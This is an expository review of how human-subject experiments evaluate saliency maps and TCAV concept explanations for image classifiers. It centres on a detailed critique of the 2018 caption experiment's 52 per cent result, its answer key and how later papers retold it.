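# Human-subject tests of saliency maps and concept-based explanations

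## Saliency maps, concept-based explanations and how people are asked to judge them

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "zebra" or "taxi", to a picture. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights on labelled examples until the network labels most of them correctly. Nobody writes down a rule for telling a zebra from a horse, and inspecting the weights does not reveal one, so a network can label pictures correctly for reasons its builders would reject. It may rely on a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray.

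Researchers developed saliency maps and concept-based explanations to show people what a model relies on. A saliency map gives each pixel or region of a picture a score for its importance to the model's output, and software usually displays the scores as a heatmap. A concept-based explanation scores the importance of ideas that people recognise, such as "stripes" or "caption text". Research groups have tested whether people can tell from these explanations what the model relies on, mostly with crowdworkers, who are paid per task through an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk.

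A picture enters the network as a list of numbers $x$, the colour values of its pixels. The network computes a score $S_k(x)$ for every class $k$ and answers with the highest-scoring class. It computes these scores in layers, and each layer uses the numbers from the layer before to compute new ones, called its activations. If $f_l(x)$ denotes the activations of layer $l$, and $h_{l,k}$ denotes the function that the rest of the network applies to them to get the score for class $k$, then $S_k(x) = h_{l,k}(f_l(x))$.

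### Saliency maps

The simplest saliency map is the plain gradient of the class score:

$$M_k(x)=\frac{\partial S_k(x)}{\partial x}$$

For each pixel, the gradient is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel changed by a tiny amount. But a feature can matter a great deal even when tiny changes to it have no effect on the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-variable network whose output equals $x$ until $x$ reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the output is 1 and the gradient is 0, so the plain gradient gives no credit to the only input.

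Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of any features (for pictures, usually a black image) and averages the gradient along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$. It then multiplies the average by the difference between the two:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S_k\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the one-variable example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the input difference of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the rise in the output. In general, the attributions over all pixels add up to $S_k(x)-S_k(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

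Because the method multiplies by $x_i-x'_i$, a black pixel gets no attribution when the baseline is also black, regardless of how the network uses that pixel. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a black camera, whose pixels can never be highlighted in such a map.

Plain gradients also look noisy, with bright specks scattered over the picture. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the gradient fluctuates sharply between pictures that a person cannot tell apart, and proposed averaging it over $n$ copies of the picture with random noise $g_j$ added to each:

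$$\hat M_k(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}M_k(x+g_j),\qquad g_j\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range made the maps look better, and that using more than about 50 noisy copies made little visible difference. They had no independent knowledge of what the network relied on, so they judged the maps partly by whether the highlights fell on the object instead of the background. They acknowledged that the specks might be a true description of the network.

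GradCAM, introduced in *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), makes a coarse heatmap from the last layer whose activations keep the picture's spatial layout. It weights each of that layer's feature maps by its average gradient for the class, adds them up and keeps the positive part. Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each step back through the network, which produces crisp pictures. Guided GradCAM multiplies the GradCAM heatmap by the Guided Backpropagation output.

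### Concepts

Each of these maps describes one picture. If the ears are bright in the map for one cat and dim in the map for another, the reader has to compare many maps to work out whether ears matter to the class "cat". Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a method that gives one number for a whole class and a concept the user chooses.

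To test whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" prediction, an analyst collects pictures of striped things and random pictures. About 30 pictures per concept were enough in one example. The analyst runs both sets through the network, records the activations at some layer $l$, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier's boundary is flat in the space of activations. The concept activation vector (CAV), $v_C^l$, is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

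Next comes the question of whether moving the activations in that direction raises the zebra score. For a single picture the directional derivative gives the answer:

$$D_{C,k,l}(x)=\nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)\cdot v_C^l$$

With only two activations one can do this by hand. Let the CAV be $(0.6,\,0.8)$. If the gradient of the zebra score for some picture is $(3,-1)$, the derivative is $1.8-0.8=1.0$, and a small step towards "striped" raises the score. If the gradient for another picture is $(1,-2)$, the derivative is $0.6-1.6=-1.0$, and the same step lowers it. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures $X_k$ for which the derivative is positive:

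$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l}=\frac{|\{x\in X_k : D_{C,k,l}(x)>0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

If 80 of 100 zebra pictures have a positive derivative, the score is 0.8. Only the signs of the derivatives count, so 80 tiny positive derivatives give the same score as 80 enormous ones. It is easy to misread 0.8 as meaning that stripes account for 80 per cent of the decision.

TCAV scores can also mislead, because any set of pictures, even one with nothing in common, yields a CAV with some score. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and run a t-test of whether the scores differ from 0.5 on average. Scores of 0.79, 0.82 and 0.80 on successive runs would suggest a real concept, while 0.8, 0.3 and 0.4 would not. In their own experiments, they used this test to reject the concept "dotted", which had scored high for zebras at one layer. *Human-Centered Concept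 Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes a slightly different test, which compares the concept's scores with those of CAVs trained on random pictures. That version can be harder to pass, since a single random direction may happen to score well above 0.5.

A concept that passes the test is related to the class, but it need not be the main thing the network relies on. The analyst also cannot tell from the score whether they forgot to test the concept that matters most. Yeh and colleagues illustrate how much one missing concept can matter with a model that outputs whether an odd number of yes/no features are present. Someone who knows all the features but one can predict the output no better than chance.

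Discovery methods search the activations for recurring patterns instead of starting from a concept the analyst chose. They either cluster the activations of many image patches or factorise the matrix of activations into a small number of directions. They can find patterns nobody thought to test, but their output is unnamed groups of example patches, and a person has to work out what, if anything, the patches in a group have in common.

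### From the model to a judgement

Several steps separate the network from a participant's answer. The network uses certain features of the picture. The explanation method computes numbers that may or may not reflect those features. Software turns the numbers into a display, and the participant draws a conclusion from it.

The way a saliency map is displayed affects how people judge it. A few pixels often have gradients far above the rest, and Smilkov and colleagues report that the map may come out almost entirely black unless extreme values are capped (they cap at the 99th percentile). The designer also has to decide whether to colour negative and positive values differently or show only absolute size. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) drew GradCAM maps as heatmaps, contour lines or plain black-and-white masks, and asked participants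 whether the map was well aligned with an object in the picture. The type of display significantly changed the answers. Participants were also more forgiving of maps that spilled over the object's edge than of maps that covered too little of it.

Readers also bring their own ideas of what a saliency map is for. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) write in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that the field has no consensus on which question a map answers. "Why husky?" and "why husky and not shih-tzu?" call for different maps. Fur texture may separate the two breeds but be irrelevant to why the picture is a dog and not a cat. Someone who takes a map as the answer to the wrong question will draw a false conclusion even if the map is good. Zhao and colleagues describe another error, in which a viewer sees that the highlights cover a beagle and concludes that the model's answer is "beagle" when it is "grass".

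An experiment with human participants measures this whole chain at once. Suppose participants choose between two options, the method marks the correct one in 80 per cent of cases, and participants read the map correctly 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the map is right. They will answer correctly in $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=68$ per cent of cases (the second term counts the cases where two mistakes cancel out). A flawless method would give the same result if participants read its maps correctly 68 per cent of the time. A poor score alone therefore does not show that the method is at fault. A good score does not fully establish that the method works either, because participants may have got the answer from the picture and their general knowledge without using the map.

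Sundararajan and colleagues described a similar problem in tests without human participants. Every empirical test they could think of failed to separate errors in the model from errors in the attribution method and side effects of altering the image. Human studies add two more possible sources of error.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model relies on, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often conflate the two and that doing so is dangerous. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation looks sensible but does not reflect the model's reasoning, it may be worse than no explanation.

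In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) gave the best-known evidence that a saliency map can be plausible without being faithful. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a network trained on a large collection of everyday photographs, with random numbers. They did this in 17 stages, starting at the output and working down until nothing the network had learned was left, and recomputed the saliency maps at each stage. A map that depends on what the network has learned should look very different by the last stage.

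The plain gradient and GradCAM maps changed as the layers were randomised. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps hardly changed, and still showed crisp pictures of the object when the network could no longer recognise anything. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several stages, although the ranking of pixels by signed importance lost all correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were random. This is probably because the method multiplies by the input, so much of what is visible in the map is the photograph itself. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an ordinary edge detector, which uses no model, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

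Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) criticise the randomisation check in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They observe that a map of pure noise would get a top score, because the check favours any map that looks different after randomisation. They also show that randomising only the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers don't detect the surface of a lake, for example, no upper layers, trained or random, can respond to it, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. When they covered image regions in order of saliency with patches from a blurred copy, Guided Backpropagation did considerably better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the check's outcome depends on the task. Plain and guided backpropagation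 both passed on specially built pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label.

The objections are good reasons not to use the check to rank methods. But the argument about the lower layers is weaker once the whole network is random, because no trained layer remains for a map to be faithful to. Nobody in this dispute defends trusting a map because it looks right, which is the practice Adebayo and colleagues set out to attack.

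Researchers also try to measure faithfulness automatically, without human subjects. They usually use deletion tests like the one with the blurred patches, removing the most salient regions first and measuring how fast the model's confidence falls. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) combines such a test with weight randomisation. Removing pixels in GradCAM's order gave an area under the confidence curve of 0.081, compared with 0.211 for random order (lower is better).

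The size of such a gap depends on what replaces the removed pixels. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared saliency methods on a classifier of breast MRI scans. With black patches, the best method scored 0.346, almost the same as random order at 0.355. When they instead blocked the patches inside the network's computation, the same method scored 0.336 and random order 0.512. Black patches probably disrupt the network's predictions because they look unusual, regardless of what they cover.

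*There is More to Attention* (2025) takes the minority view that plausibility should take precedence over other criteria, including faithfulness, because saliency maps exist for people to look at. It measures plausibility as agreement with where humans look in a picture. Putting plausibility first seems wrong for the purpose at hand. If a network relies on the hospital tag, a faithful map is useful because it highlights the tag, but it would score badly on plausibility because no radiologist would look there for disease.

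Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who already understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They conclude that human judgement measures only plausibility. This objection is hard to answer when researchers ask people "is this a good explanation?" It has less force when researchers have ground truth, meaning they know independently what the model relies on, usually because they built the dataset themselves or intervened on the inputs. Participants in such an experiment say what they think the model relies on instead of judging the explanation, and the researchers mark their answers.

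### What participants are asked

The experiments differ a good deal in what they ask, and above all in whether the question has a right answer.

| Task | Is there a right answer? |
|---|---|
| Rate how important a feature was to the model | Only with ground truth about the model |
| Pick out the features the model relies on | Only with ground truth about the model |
| Predict the model's output on a new input | Yes: run the model |
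| Spot the model's errors | Yes: compare its output with the true label |
| Recommend for or against deployment | Only if the researchers know of a fault, usually because they planted it |
| Rate satisfaction or trust | No |

Even with ground truth, researchers can only partly check a rating. In their caption experiment, Kim and colleagues had workers rate the importance of the image and the caption on ten-point scales. They could check whether workers gave the higher rating to the right one, but not whether a score such as 7 out of 10 was correct, because no fact about a network determines that number.

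Asking people to predict a model's output measures simulatability, which is how well they can anticipate the model on new inputs. This task is convenient because researchers can get the right answer by running the model. But people can often guess a decent classifier's output from the picture alone, so a score means little without a baseline group that does the same task with no explanation.

Spotting errors also has a clear answer, but it depends on whether the model is right, not on what the model relies on. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary text system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the punctuation and would catch more errors, even though the highlights were random. The same caution applies to an experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues, in which untrained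 participants used maps to tell a stronger network from a weaker one although both had made identical predictions. The right answer was the more accurate network, and picking it does not require knowing what either network relied on.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations by who takes part and how realistic the task is. Application-grounded evaluation tests experts on the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, and ideally compares the method with explanations written by other people. Human-grounded evaluation gives lay people a simplified task. The paper suggests three such tasks: choosing the better of two explanations, predicting the model's output from an input and an explanation (forward simulation), and saying how the input would have to change for the model to give a different output (counterfactual simulation).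 Functionally grounded evaluation uses a formal proxy for explanation quality instead of human participants. Deletion tests belong in this category.

Experiments with crowdworkers are nearly all human-grounded. They are cheap and can include many people, but crowdworkers differ from the doctors or engineers who would use the explanations in practice. Doshi-Velez and Kim say it is an open problem which features of the real task a simplified version must keep.

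## The 2018 caption experiment

The caption experiment comes from the TCAV paper that Kim and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2018. Its first purpose was to check TCAV. On an ordinary network, a high TCAV score for "striped" in the class "zebra" is plausible but can't be checked, because nobody independently knows how much the network relies on stripes. So Kim and colleagues trained networks that could get the label from either the object in a photograph or a word written on it, and then worked out which of the two each network had used. They compared the TCAV scores with these results, and then tested whether crowdworkers could tell from saliency maps which one a network had used.

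### Photographs with a word on them

The dataset had three arbitrarily chosen classes: zebras, cabs and cucumbers. Each photograph had a caption along the bottom. With probability $p$, the noise parameter, a random word such as "rabbit" replaced the correct caption. Kim and colleagues trained four networks, each on a dataset with a different value of $p$.

The table below shows this calculation for 100 photographs of cabs. The last column gives the best accuracy a network could reach from captions alone, assuming that the three classes are equally common and that the random words never include a class name.

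| Noise | Captions on 100 cab photographs | Best accuracy from captions alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | "cab" on all 100 | 100% |
| 30% | "cab" on about 70, random words on about 30 | about 80% |
| 100% | random words on all 100 | 33%, the same as guessing |

(At 30 per cent noise, such a network gets the 70 correctly captioned cabs right, and guessing gets it a third of the other 30.)

At 0 per cent noise, the captions are enough to label every picture, and the photographs may well be enough too. Training only rewards correct labels, so the network could learn to use the word, the object or both. At 30 per cent, the captions are still a good guide to the class, but a network that uses only captions will make mistakes that the photographs could have prevented. At 100 per cent, the captions carry no information about the class, so a network that does better than guessing must be using the photographs.

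The noise level alone therefore doesn't show what a network learned, except at the top of the scale. Kim and colleagues therefore tested each network on images without captions. Its accuracy should stay high if it had been using the photograph and fall if it had been using the caption. Suppose two networks both label 95 per cent of captioned cucumbers correctly, but without captions one gets 93 per cent right and the other gets 40. The first must have learned what cucumbers look like, while the second mostly depended on the word. The paper calls the result of this test an "approximated ground truth". In the slides for their conference talk, the researchers equate accuracy on caption-free images with the importance of the image.

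The networks recognised cabs well without captions at every noise level. Even the network whose training captions were always correct relied more on the photograph than on the caption. Accuracy on cucumber images without captions rose as the training captions became less reliable, which suggests that the networks learned to use the captions when these were reliable and otherwise learned to recognise cucumbers in the photographs.

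The paper does not explain why cabs and cucumbers differ. Perhaps a taxi's colour and shape are easier to pick up than a printed word, while cucumbers are harder because they may appear whole, sliced or in a salad. The right answer depends on both the network and the class, since one network can rely on the photograph for cabs and on the caption for cucumbers.

### How the TCAV scores compared

To run TCAV on these networks, the researchers needed one concept activation vector for the image and another for the caption. They used each class's pictures as examples of the image concept. For the caption concept, they used pictures with the caption intact and all other pixels randomly shuffled, which keeps the photograph's colours but leaves only the caption recognisable.

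They then plotted the TCAV scores against the noise level and compared them with the accuracy on caption-free images. For cabs, the image concept's score was high at every noise level, as was the accuracy. For cucumbers, both increased with the noise. Kim and colleagues describe the match as close. They do not report this comparison for zebras.

No crowdworkers took part in this half of the experiment. The researchers compared one set of computed numbers with another.

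### What the crowdworkers did

The researchers then asked whether saliency maps could do this too. They first examined the maps for cabs themselves. All four networks relied much more on the photograph than on the caption, but the researchers could not see this clearly in the maps. They then recruited 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to measure how well the maps conveyed it.

They simplified the experiment by using only two of the four networks, those trained with 0 and 100 per cent noise. They also used two kinds of saliency map, Integrated Gradients (which averages gradients along a path from a blank image) and SmoothGrad (which averages them over noisy copies of the picture). Each worker saw only one of the networks and did six tasks in random order, one for each combination of the three classes and the two kinds of map.

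In each task, the worker first saw four images along with their saliency maps. The worker then gave three ratings:

- how important the image was to the model, on a ten-point scale
- how important the caption was to the model, on a ten-point scale
- how confident they were in these answers, on a five-point scale

The experiment had 12 conditions, one for each combination of two networks, three classes and two kinds of map. If all 50 workers finished their six tasks, they produced 300 pairs of importance ratings, or about 25 per condition if the workers were evenly divided between the networks. They rated 60 different images and 120 different maps, which is consistent with one map of each kind per image. If the maps were spread evenly, each condition had ten. A worker saw only four of the maps in a condition, so two workers in the same condition probably judged partly different sets of images.

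Whether an answer is correct depends only on which of the two importance ratings is higher. For cabs, a worker who rates the image 6 and the caption 5 is as correct as one who rates them 8 and 3.

### What they found

The workers identified the more important source 52 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. In 300 answers, that is about 156 correct instead of 150.

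An average near 50 per cent could mean that the maps were uninformative in every condition, or that they helped workers in some conditions and misled them in others. Kim and colleagues therefore also examined each condition separately with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether one of two paired ratings tends to be higher than the other. The test takes the difference between each worker's image and caption ratings, ranks the differences by size, ignoring their sign, and then adds up the ranks separately for positive and negative differences.

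Suppose five workers rate the image 3 points above the caption, 1 below, 5 above, 2 above and 4 below. Ranked by size, the differences in favour of the image have ranks 3, 5 and 2, which add up to 10, and the other two have ranks 1 and 4, which add up to 5. If people were equally likely to lean either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 62.5 per cent of the time, so these five answers would be no evidence that workers saw a difference. The test can detect a difference with 25 workers and a more uneven split.

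In at least seven of the 12 conditions, either the two ratings did not differ significantly or the workers significantly favoured the wrong source. In the rest, the workers as a group significantly favoured the right source, judging from the maps.

Those successes were split between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. For each of the six combinations of network and class, at most one of the two conveyed the right source. No more than five conditions succeeded, so there was at least one combination for which neither kind of map worked. This makes it hard to solve the problem by picking the better method, because an analyst with a new network would have to know in advance which kind of map to believe for each class, and with that knowledge would have little need for the maps.

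Workers marked a similar share of correct and incorrect answers as "very confident", so their confidence did not help to identify the correct ones. For example, if 52 of 100 answers are correct and an illustrative quarter of each group are marked very confident, keeping only those answers would leave 13 correct and 12 incorrect, which is still 52 per cent correct. If the workers had been unsure whenever the maps misled them, discarding the doubtful answers would have raised that percentage.

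### The cabs

The paper uses cabs as its example. The network with 0 per cent noise was trained on cab photographs that all had the caption "cab". Although it could have learned to rely on the word, it still recognised cabs when the researchers removed the captions, so the correct answer was that the photograph mattered more than the caption. Workers who saw this network's maps rated the caption as more important.

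A developer who accepted the workers' conclusion would expect this network to fail on photographs of cabs without captions. They might delay its release or collect new training pictures to fix a dependence on captions that the network did not have, at least for the cab class.

In the network with 100 per cent noise, the captions were useless throughout training, so anyone who knew this could have identified the photograph as the source without seeing the maps. Workers using the maps found no difference in importance between the photograph and the caption. The TCAV scores were correctly higher for the image concept than for the caption concept in both networks.

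### From one experiment to a standard argument

In reporting these results, Kim and colleagues draw the fairly modest conclusion that interpreting a network from saliency maps alone "could be misleading". They are blunter in their overview of the paper's results, where they write that saliency maps "are unable to communicate this ground truth to humans". In the closing section, they recommend TCAV as a useful technique in an analyst's toolbox and do not mention the human experiment.

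Later papers made stronger claims about the human result. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) introduced ACE, a method that finds concepts by clustering pieces of images and scores them with TCAV. To explain why the field needs concepts, they first list technical weaknesses of methods that score individual features. For example, shifting all the inputs by a constant changes some saliency maps but not the classification. They then call the human evidence "a more important concern". They write that people who saw identical explanations confidently found evidence for contradictory conclusions, and they attribute this to confirmation bias, a term the 2018 paper does not use.

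The human evidence seemed more important because somebody may yet invent a map that ignores constant shifts, but the caption experiment raised the possibility that people would misread the maps anyway. The task also seemed well suited to saliency maps. There were only two possible answers, and they occupied different parts of the picture, so a worker only had to compare the highlights on the caption with those on the rest.

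That comparison may be hard to make. In *TCAV*, an earlier version of the paper, Kim, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) accepted that saliency maps often pick out regions that seem relevant, but objected that there is no meaningful way to quantify a region's brightness. If a small caption is bright all over and a large cab has scattered bright specks, it is unclear whether to compare their total brightness, their average brightness or their brightest points. Readers of TCAV scores don't have to make this choice, because the calculation gives one number for the image and one for the caption.

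The talk slides illustrate a broader version of the same argument with a photograph of a person at a cash machine. People want to know whether the person mattered, whether the person mattered more than the machine, and whether the same holds for other pictures of cash machines. In the caption experiment, workers had to answer a question of this kind using only four maps.

Yeh and colleagues take this view in their review of concept-based explanations. Their section on empirical evidence for such explanations covers only the caption experiment. They suggest that TCAV did better because it scores concepts that people have defined, while saliency maps score raw features. Part of the experiment's early reputation comes from Kim, who helped run it and co-authored both this review and the ACE paper.

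Müller (2024), in a review that does not promote concept-based methods, also cites the caption experiment as evidence that saliency maps can lead people to misjudge which features matter. The review, *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, covers 68 user studies of saliency maps and discusses concept-based explanations only as a comparison. Müller found that saliency maps sometimes improved people's performance, but that studies showing no effect or a harmful one were quite common.

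## What the 52 per cent result does and does not show

Yeh and colleagues offer the caption experiment as evidence that concept-based explanations communicate better than saliency maps. That claim compares how well people do with two kinds of explanation, but the 2018 paper describes people using only saliency maps.

### Nobody saw a TCAV score

All 50 workers judged the networks from saliency maps. Kim and colleagues report no group of workers who saw TCAV scores, and the slides for their conference talk give human performance for saliency maps only. The 2017 version of the paper has no such group either, because all its experiments used a ready-made network with public weights rather than the networks trained on captioned images.

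The 52 per cent therefore measures a method, a display and a reader together, while the TCAV result measures a method alone. Yet Yeh and colleagues write that users were "almost always" able to name the right source when they had TCAV scores. Their account differs from the original in other ways too:

| | Kim and colleagues | Yeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the workers saw | Saliency maps | Saliency maps and TCAV scores |
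| What the 52% counts | How often the maps conveyed the right source | The share of users who were right |
| The two networks | One trained with 0% caption noise, one with 100% | One that depends on the text, one that depends on the object |
| How the researchers knew the right answer | Accuracy without captions | Accuracy with only the object and with only the text |

The difference in the third row is substantial. By the original paper's test, both networks relied more on the photograph than on the text to recognise cabs, so neither was simply "the text network".

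Yeh and colleagues describe a study of 50 people, but they give no figure for "almost always" and do not say how many of the 50 saw TCAV scores. Been Kim co-wrote both texts, so the sentence may describe a group of workers that the 2018 paper left out. It seems more likely that Yeh and colleagues, in retelling the result, turned the close match between TCAV scores and accuracy into a statement about users. Unless someone publishes the data, the sentence should not count as evidence about people.

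A defender of TCAV could reply that the result of the missing condition is easy to guess. A worker who sees 0.9 for the image and 0.4 for the caption only has to pick the larger number, and will be right whenever the scores are. That is probably true, but such a test would mostly show that people can compare two numbers. It would not show whether they understand what a score of 0.9 means or can act on it. (Other researchers later did show people TCAV scores, in a study of whether explanations expose a spurious cue.)

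### A network can do well without captions and still follow them

The answer key is also a problem, because it came from each network's accuracy on images without captions. A network with high accuracy on those images can find the label from the photograph alone, but it may still use a caption when there is one.

Two hypothetical networks add up points for each class. In network A, a photograph of a cab adds 2 points to "cab" and the printed word "cab" adds 5. In network B, the photograph adds 5 and the word adds 2. Each network uses the same point values for zebras and cucumbers.

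| Picture | Network A answers | Network B answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cab photograph, no caption | cab | cab |
| Caption "cab", no photograph | cab | cab |
| Cab photograph, caption "cab" | cab | cab |
| Cab photograph, caption "cucumber" | cucumber (5 points to 2) | cab (5 points to 2) |

Both networks classify every image correctly without captions, so the accuracy test would indicate that both rely on the photograph. But when the caption and photograph disagree, network A always predicts the class named in the caption.

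*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026), which proposes testing explanations on artificial data, defines ground truth as each feature's actual contribution to the prediction, even when the model relies on a spurious cue. By that definition, the correct totals for network A are 2 for the photograph and 5 for the caption. Integrated Gradients would give these totals if a blank image scores zero, because its attributions add up to the rise in the score and the two sources occupy separate pixels. A worker who read network A's map correctly would therefore answer "caption", but the accuracy test would mark that answer wrong.

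TCAV would not distinguish the two networks. Assuming that the concept vectors separate the two sources cleanly, a small step towards either concept raises the cab score for every cab picture in both A and B, so all the TCAV scores would be 1.

Real networks are more complicated, but the same doubt applies to the paper's main example. In the training data for the network with 0 per cent noise, captions always matched the photographs, so nothing discouraged the network from favouring the caption over the photograph. Workers who saw its maps for cabs rated the caption as more important. Kim and colleagues count this as a mistake, and it may have been one, but the accuracy test cannot establish that. The doubt does not apply to the network with 100 per cent noise. Its training captions carried no information about the class, so workers who saw no difference in importance between the caption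 and the image were wrong.

The test in the last row of the table, printing "cucumber" on photographs of cabs and counting how often the network still answers "cab", would settle the matter. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2021) ran a thorough version of this kind of check on artificial pictures, each of which could contain a letter, a large box and a small box. It generated all 12 combinations and compared pictures that differed in a single object to verify which objects changed the network's answer. The equivalent for the captioned photographs would cross four options for the photograph (zebra, cab, cucumber or none) with the same four for the caption. Six of the 16 combinations would put the wrong class name on a photograph.

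Such a check might also show that the question has no single answer. In one of Joon Sik Kim and colleagues' tasks, the network has to use the large box if the small box is present and the letter if the small box is absent. A network trained on captioned images could follow a similar rule, using the word whenever it recognises one and the photograph only when it does not. It would do perfectly on caption-free images but never use the photograph when an image has a normal caption.

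Low accuracy is also ambiguous. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* notes that removing a feature from natural data can produce inputs unlike the model's training data. Every training picture in the caption experiment had a caption, so a network might misclassify a photograph without one partly because it differs from the training pictures.

Kim and colleagues call their ground truth "approximated". Accuracy on cucumbers also rose as the captions became less reliable, as a measure of reliance on the photograph should, so the test is reasonable for comparing networks at different noise levels. But the workers had to judge whether the photograph or the caption mattered more to one particular network, and that cannot be determined from caption-free accuracy alone.

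### Habits and ties

If the answer key is right, "image" was the correct answer for at least four of the six combinations of network and class: all three classes in the network with 100 per cent noise, and cabs in the network with 0 per cent noise. For cucumbers in the network with 0 per cent noise, the answer was probably "caption". Kim and colleagues do not give the answer for zebras in that network.

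Because the answer key is so uneven, a worker's tendency to favour one answer affects the score. The table shows what workers would score if they learned nothing from the maps and answered "image" some fixed share of the time.

| Share of "image" answers | Score if "image" is right in 4 of 6 | Score if "image" is right in 5 of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 17% |
| 30% | 43% | 37% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
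| 56% | 52% | 54% |
| 100% | 67% | 83% |

A slight preference for "image" is thus enough to produce 52 per cent from useless maps, but useful maps can produce the same score. In the last column, for example, workers would also score about 52 per cent if they read the right answer off the map a quarter of the time and otherwise guessed, saying "caption" in 70 per cent of their guesses.

If workers answered from habit alone, they would say "image" as often when "caption" was right as when "image" was right. Comparing the two rates would therefore help separate habit from information, but Kim and colleagues report neither rate. They also had no baseline group that judged the photographs without maps.

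In their results, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad never succeeded on the same network and class, which counts against habit as the whole explanation. Each worker judged both kinds of map for every class, so a habit would have carried over from one kind to the other, and the two would have tended to succeed together. The maps therefore probably changed some answers, although with about 25 workers per condition, chance could easily have made one result significant and the other not.

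Ties are a smaller worry, but they could matter with a result this close to 50 per cent. Workers gave two separate ratings on ten-point scales and could choose the same number for both. Somebody who picks both numbers at random will tie one time in ten and rate the right source higher only 45 per cent of the time. If the researchers counted ties as wrong, 52 per cent should be compared with 45 per cent, not 50. If they left ties out, the 52 per cent is based on fewer answers than the workers gave. The researchers do not report which they did.

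### How much 300 answers can show

If all 50 workers finished their six tasks and the 52 per cent pools all their answers, it rests on 300 judgements. Treating these as independent gives a 95 per cent interval of

$$0.52\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.52\times0.48}{300}}$$

or about 46 to 58 per cent. But the answers are not independent, because each worker gave six of them, and someone who misunderstood the maps once probably did so again. With a correlation of 0.2 between the answers of the same worker (an illustrative figure), the variance grows by a factor of $1+(6-1)\times0.2=2$. The 300 answers are then worth only 150 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 44 to 60 per cent.

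This is precise enough to show that the maps did not work well overall. If workers could get 70 per cent right using these maps, a result of 52 per cent would be very unlikely. But it is not precise enough to tell whether the maps helped a little or not at all.

The average also does not show how accuracy varied across the 12 conditions. If 13 of 25 workers were right in every condition, the total would be 156 correct answers out of 300, or 52 per cent. If 20 of 25 were right in five conditions and 8 of 25 in the other seven, the total would again be 156. The first case does not fit the paper, because at least one condition succeeded. The second fits what Kim and colleagues report, but so do many patterns with less variation between conditions.

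The lack of a significant difference in a condition does not show that the map was uninformative. If we count only right and wrong answers, at least 18 of 25 workers must agree for the result to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. If 65 per cent of people read a certain map correctly, at least 18 of 25 workers would do so in only about three experiments in ten. The Wilcoxon test also uses the size of the differences, so it may detect such an effect somewhat more often.

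Kim and colleagues state these results more strongly in their slides than in the paper. In the slides, they say that more than half of the conditions had "no significant consensus". In the paper, that group includes any conditions where workers significantly favoured the wrong source, which is a kind of consensus. The slides also describe people as very confident even when they are wrong. The paper's text says that right and wrong answers were "very confident" about equally often, which could be true even if hardly anyone was very confident.

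More workers would have narrowed the interval, but they would still have judged the same two networks and three classes. Another network trained on the same pictures might have relied on different cues and produced maps that were easier or harder to read.

### Who turns the pixels into concepts

The comparison also gave TCAV an advantage, because the researchers specified which two concepts it should compare. Workers with a saliency map had to add up the brightness of the caption and of the photograph by eye.

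This is an advantage for someone who already suspects the caption, and supporters of TCAV would call it the whole purpose of the method, but a computer can also add up the brightness of a saliency map.

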